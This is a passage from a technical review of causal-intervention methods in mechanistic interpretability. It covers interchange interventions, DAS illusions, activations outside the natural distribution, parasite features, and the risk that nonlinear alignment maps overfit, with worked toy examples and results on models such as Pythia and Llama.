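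They also built two transformers that behaved identically but differed in which of two identical internal states the later layers used. This is the copied-feature problem, in which you can't tell from recordings which copy the later layers use. Changing the first state produced the predicted output in all 64 cases when the later layers used it, and in none when they used the duplicate.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-14B used prompts that ask for one field of the first or last record in a table, such as the first person's job. The method was given eight of the model's internal states without labels. It tried all 840 distinct ways to arrange them in a two-by-four grid, to find one in which each state is roughly the sum of a row term and a column term. The best arrangement left 3.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 16.5% for the next best. Its two rows corresponded to the selected record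 and its four columns to the requested field.

Chen and colleagues then used an interchange intervention to test what the intermediate state represents. They took the state from a prompt in which the model had selected Alice's record and was about to give her job. They inserted it into a second prompt, which contained different data and asked for Bob's city. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B always answered with Alice's city from the second prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83% of the time. The state therefore identifies a record and doesn't contain the answer.

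This is still far from inferring a graph over all of a model's features. Chen and colleagues chose in advance the layers and tokens to examine, the grid's two-by-four shape, and a task with a very regular structure. Within those limits, they learned the operations from activations and then tested them by intervention. Most of the graphs of SAE features have not been tested this way.

### Dormant pathways

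A successful swap may not reveal how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃, and h₁ has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ is always zero, although changing it would change the output. A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't involve h₃. If x is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, the swap changes the base's hidden units to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to locate the input, but it uses the difference in h₁ between the two inputs to change h₂, a pathway that the network never uses.

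This can easily happen in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect and repeated the swap. A 100% drop in the logit difference means the model no longer favours either name on average.

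| What they swapped | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction, which lost most of its effect, is an illusion, and that the residual-stream direction, which kept most of its effect, is a genuine representation.

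Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. They argue that real representations often include directions that later layers ignore, because the inputs vary along those directions, so the test can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to h₃, which does carry the signal, and removing the disconnected part reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8.

Their figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than one unit. Rescaling it to unit length, as a swap along a direction requires, makes the output 5 again. But the suspect direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on the hidden units along only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and both vectors reduce to it. The test therefore can't separate the correct direction from the suspect one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here,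 since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two directions' roles. They consider it meaningful in GPT-2, where the pathways run through separate components.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard an intervention that changes 4% of the model's answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that circuits often divide a signal among several components, so a component is important if intervening on it consistently removes half of the logit difference.

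The first row of the table is the strongest evidence that the MLP direction is misleading. Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the original answer, but swapping one direction within them made it much weaker. The rest of the layer must therefore normally cancel that direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer might really contain two representations that cancel, but they find this implausible because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP between two communicating components. Researchers can check for a misleading direction by swapping the whole component as well as the learned direction.

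### Activations the network never produces

In the three-unit example, the swap gave h₂ a value that no input can produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) examines how common this is and when it matters. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

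Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next weight matrix maps a direction to zero, moving along it doesn't change the matrix's output. If later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusual combination of sizes makes no difference as long as the signs are right. But a shift that leaves the final answer unchanged can still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

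Harmful shifts activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example in which a network adds up three ReLU units (each of which replaces negative values with zero) and chooses class A if the total is positive. The third unit is

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is zero for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two units at zero. The network now chooses A, but only because of the third unit, which no natural input activates.

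Such a change can also go unnoticed in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value that normally makes the network choose a third class, C, once it passes 1. After the intervention, the network chooses C once the value passes 0.75. A researcher who tests only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the values the swap is meant to produce. In the adder, for a swap meant to produce S = 9 and c = 5, these would be activations from inputs such as [4, 5, 5] and [2, 7, 5]. The penalty is

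½ ‖ĥ − h̄‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h̄)

where ĥ is the activation after the swap, h̄ is the average and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, a version of the penalty used alone reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

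The penalty discourages all unnatural activations, including harmless ones. Grant and colleagues say it reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. The penalty also requires natural inputs with the right combination of values. If two variables always change together in the data, there are no examples of one changing alone.

### Parasite features

An intervention can mislead even when every direction it uses is active in normal runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Parasite Features* whether DAS could find a feature that makes a verb singular or plural depending on the gender of its subject. English has no such rule, so a competent language model shouldn't follow one.

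Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing relevant to the verb reads it. The second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A linear map can read a value along one direction, r, and write it along another, w:

ĥ = h(base) + w (r · (h(source) − h(base)))

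with r · w = 1. Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping from "woman" into "man" gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model now predicts a plural verb. Gender appears to control the verb, although the map itself supplied the connection. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

The rotations in ordinary DAS have less freedom, because a swap along one direction must read and write along that same direction. Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasites can also arise under rotations, though the conditions are stricter. For linear maps, the conditions are met if one direction cleanly separates the two kinds of input, another steers the output, and the gap between the two kinds is large enough.

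They found the gender-to-verb feature in Pythia-1B by applying a rotation and then a linear map on just two coordinates. Their second case is more worrying because researchers had taken its hypothesis seriously. When a model adds 27 and 64, it may use a variable that records whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which involves no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one.

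Several checks suggest that this variable is a parasite. Within the two learned dimensions, one direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, but the answer changed along a perpendicular direction. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, a single direction could both separate the cases and change the answer. Ablating the two dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely depends on them. The same information about carrying could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that backup components could hide the effect of an ablation, and that the model might represent the carry in a nonlinear form their map can't find.

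The penalty from Grant and colleagues would help with the two-coordinate example. Natural activations for "woman" average (1, −1), so the penalty would push the swapped activation back towards a singular verb. The penalty might not detect every parasite, because the swapped activation can resemble one the model produces for other inputs. Here, (1, 1) could be the normal activation for "women".

### Maps that fit any algorithm

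Some concepts may not lie along straight directions, which is a reason to let DAS learn curved, nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, this makes the test meaningless. Under five conditions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
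- Some activation in every layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition explains much of the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, the activation identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then act much like a lookup table, rearranging the activations so that each swap produces the output the algorithm requires. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

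In their experiments, the maps succeeded even on networks that couldn't do the task. For indirect object identification, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights. Since these models had learned nothing about language, the algorithm must have come from the maps. On a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained network.

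One possible defence is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while that of an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally, and the work on parasite features shows that linear maps can mislead too. The other defence is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The nonlinear map failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so testing on ordinary held-out pairs wasn't enough. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would give a useful baseline.

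### Several explanations for one network

Even simple maps can support more than one algorithm. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues note, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. For example, a second hypothesis about the adder with two hidden neurons is that the hidden layer already contains the total, T = a + b + c, and the output copies it. Swapping along (3, −1)/√10, the direction that determines the output, changes the neurons from (13, 3) to (20.2, 0.6). The output is then 15, the source's total, as this hypothesis predicts.

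Both hypotheses reach an IIA of 100%, although they differ on whether the network has finished adding by the hidden layer. Wu and colleagues don't regard having several abstractions as a defect, since each describes a real property of the representation. But some are more informative than others. A variable that holds the final answer is less informative because it will fit almost any network somewhere before its output. Wu and colleagues criticize a factual recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues for this reason, since the learned direction just made the model give the source prompt's answer.

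The same problem affects circuits. In a toy experiment, two different subcircuits of a small network reproduced its outputs equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. When the experimenters intervened on units that each subcircuit shared with the full network, using values from the normal range, one subcircuit predicted the resulting changes slightly better. Extreme values distinguished the subcircuits less well, because the units' response flattens out and most subcircuits then agree with the full network.

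They also intervened on units outside the subcircuits, which shouldn't affect the output if a subcircuit explains the behaviour. Values in the normal range had little effect, but extreme ones changed the output, contrary to both explanations. Both subcircuits may leave out something important. Alternatively, the extreme values may have activated pathways the network never uses on real inputs, in which case the result is weak evidence against either subcircuit.
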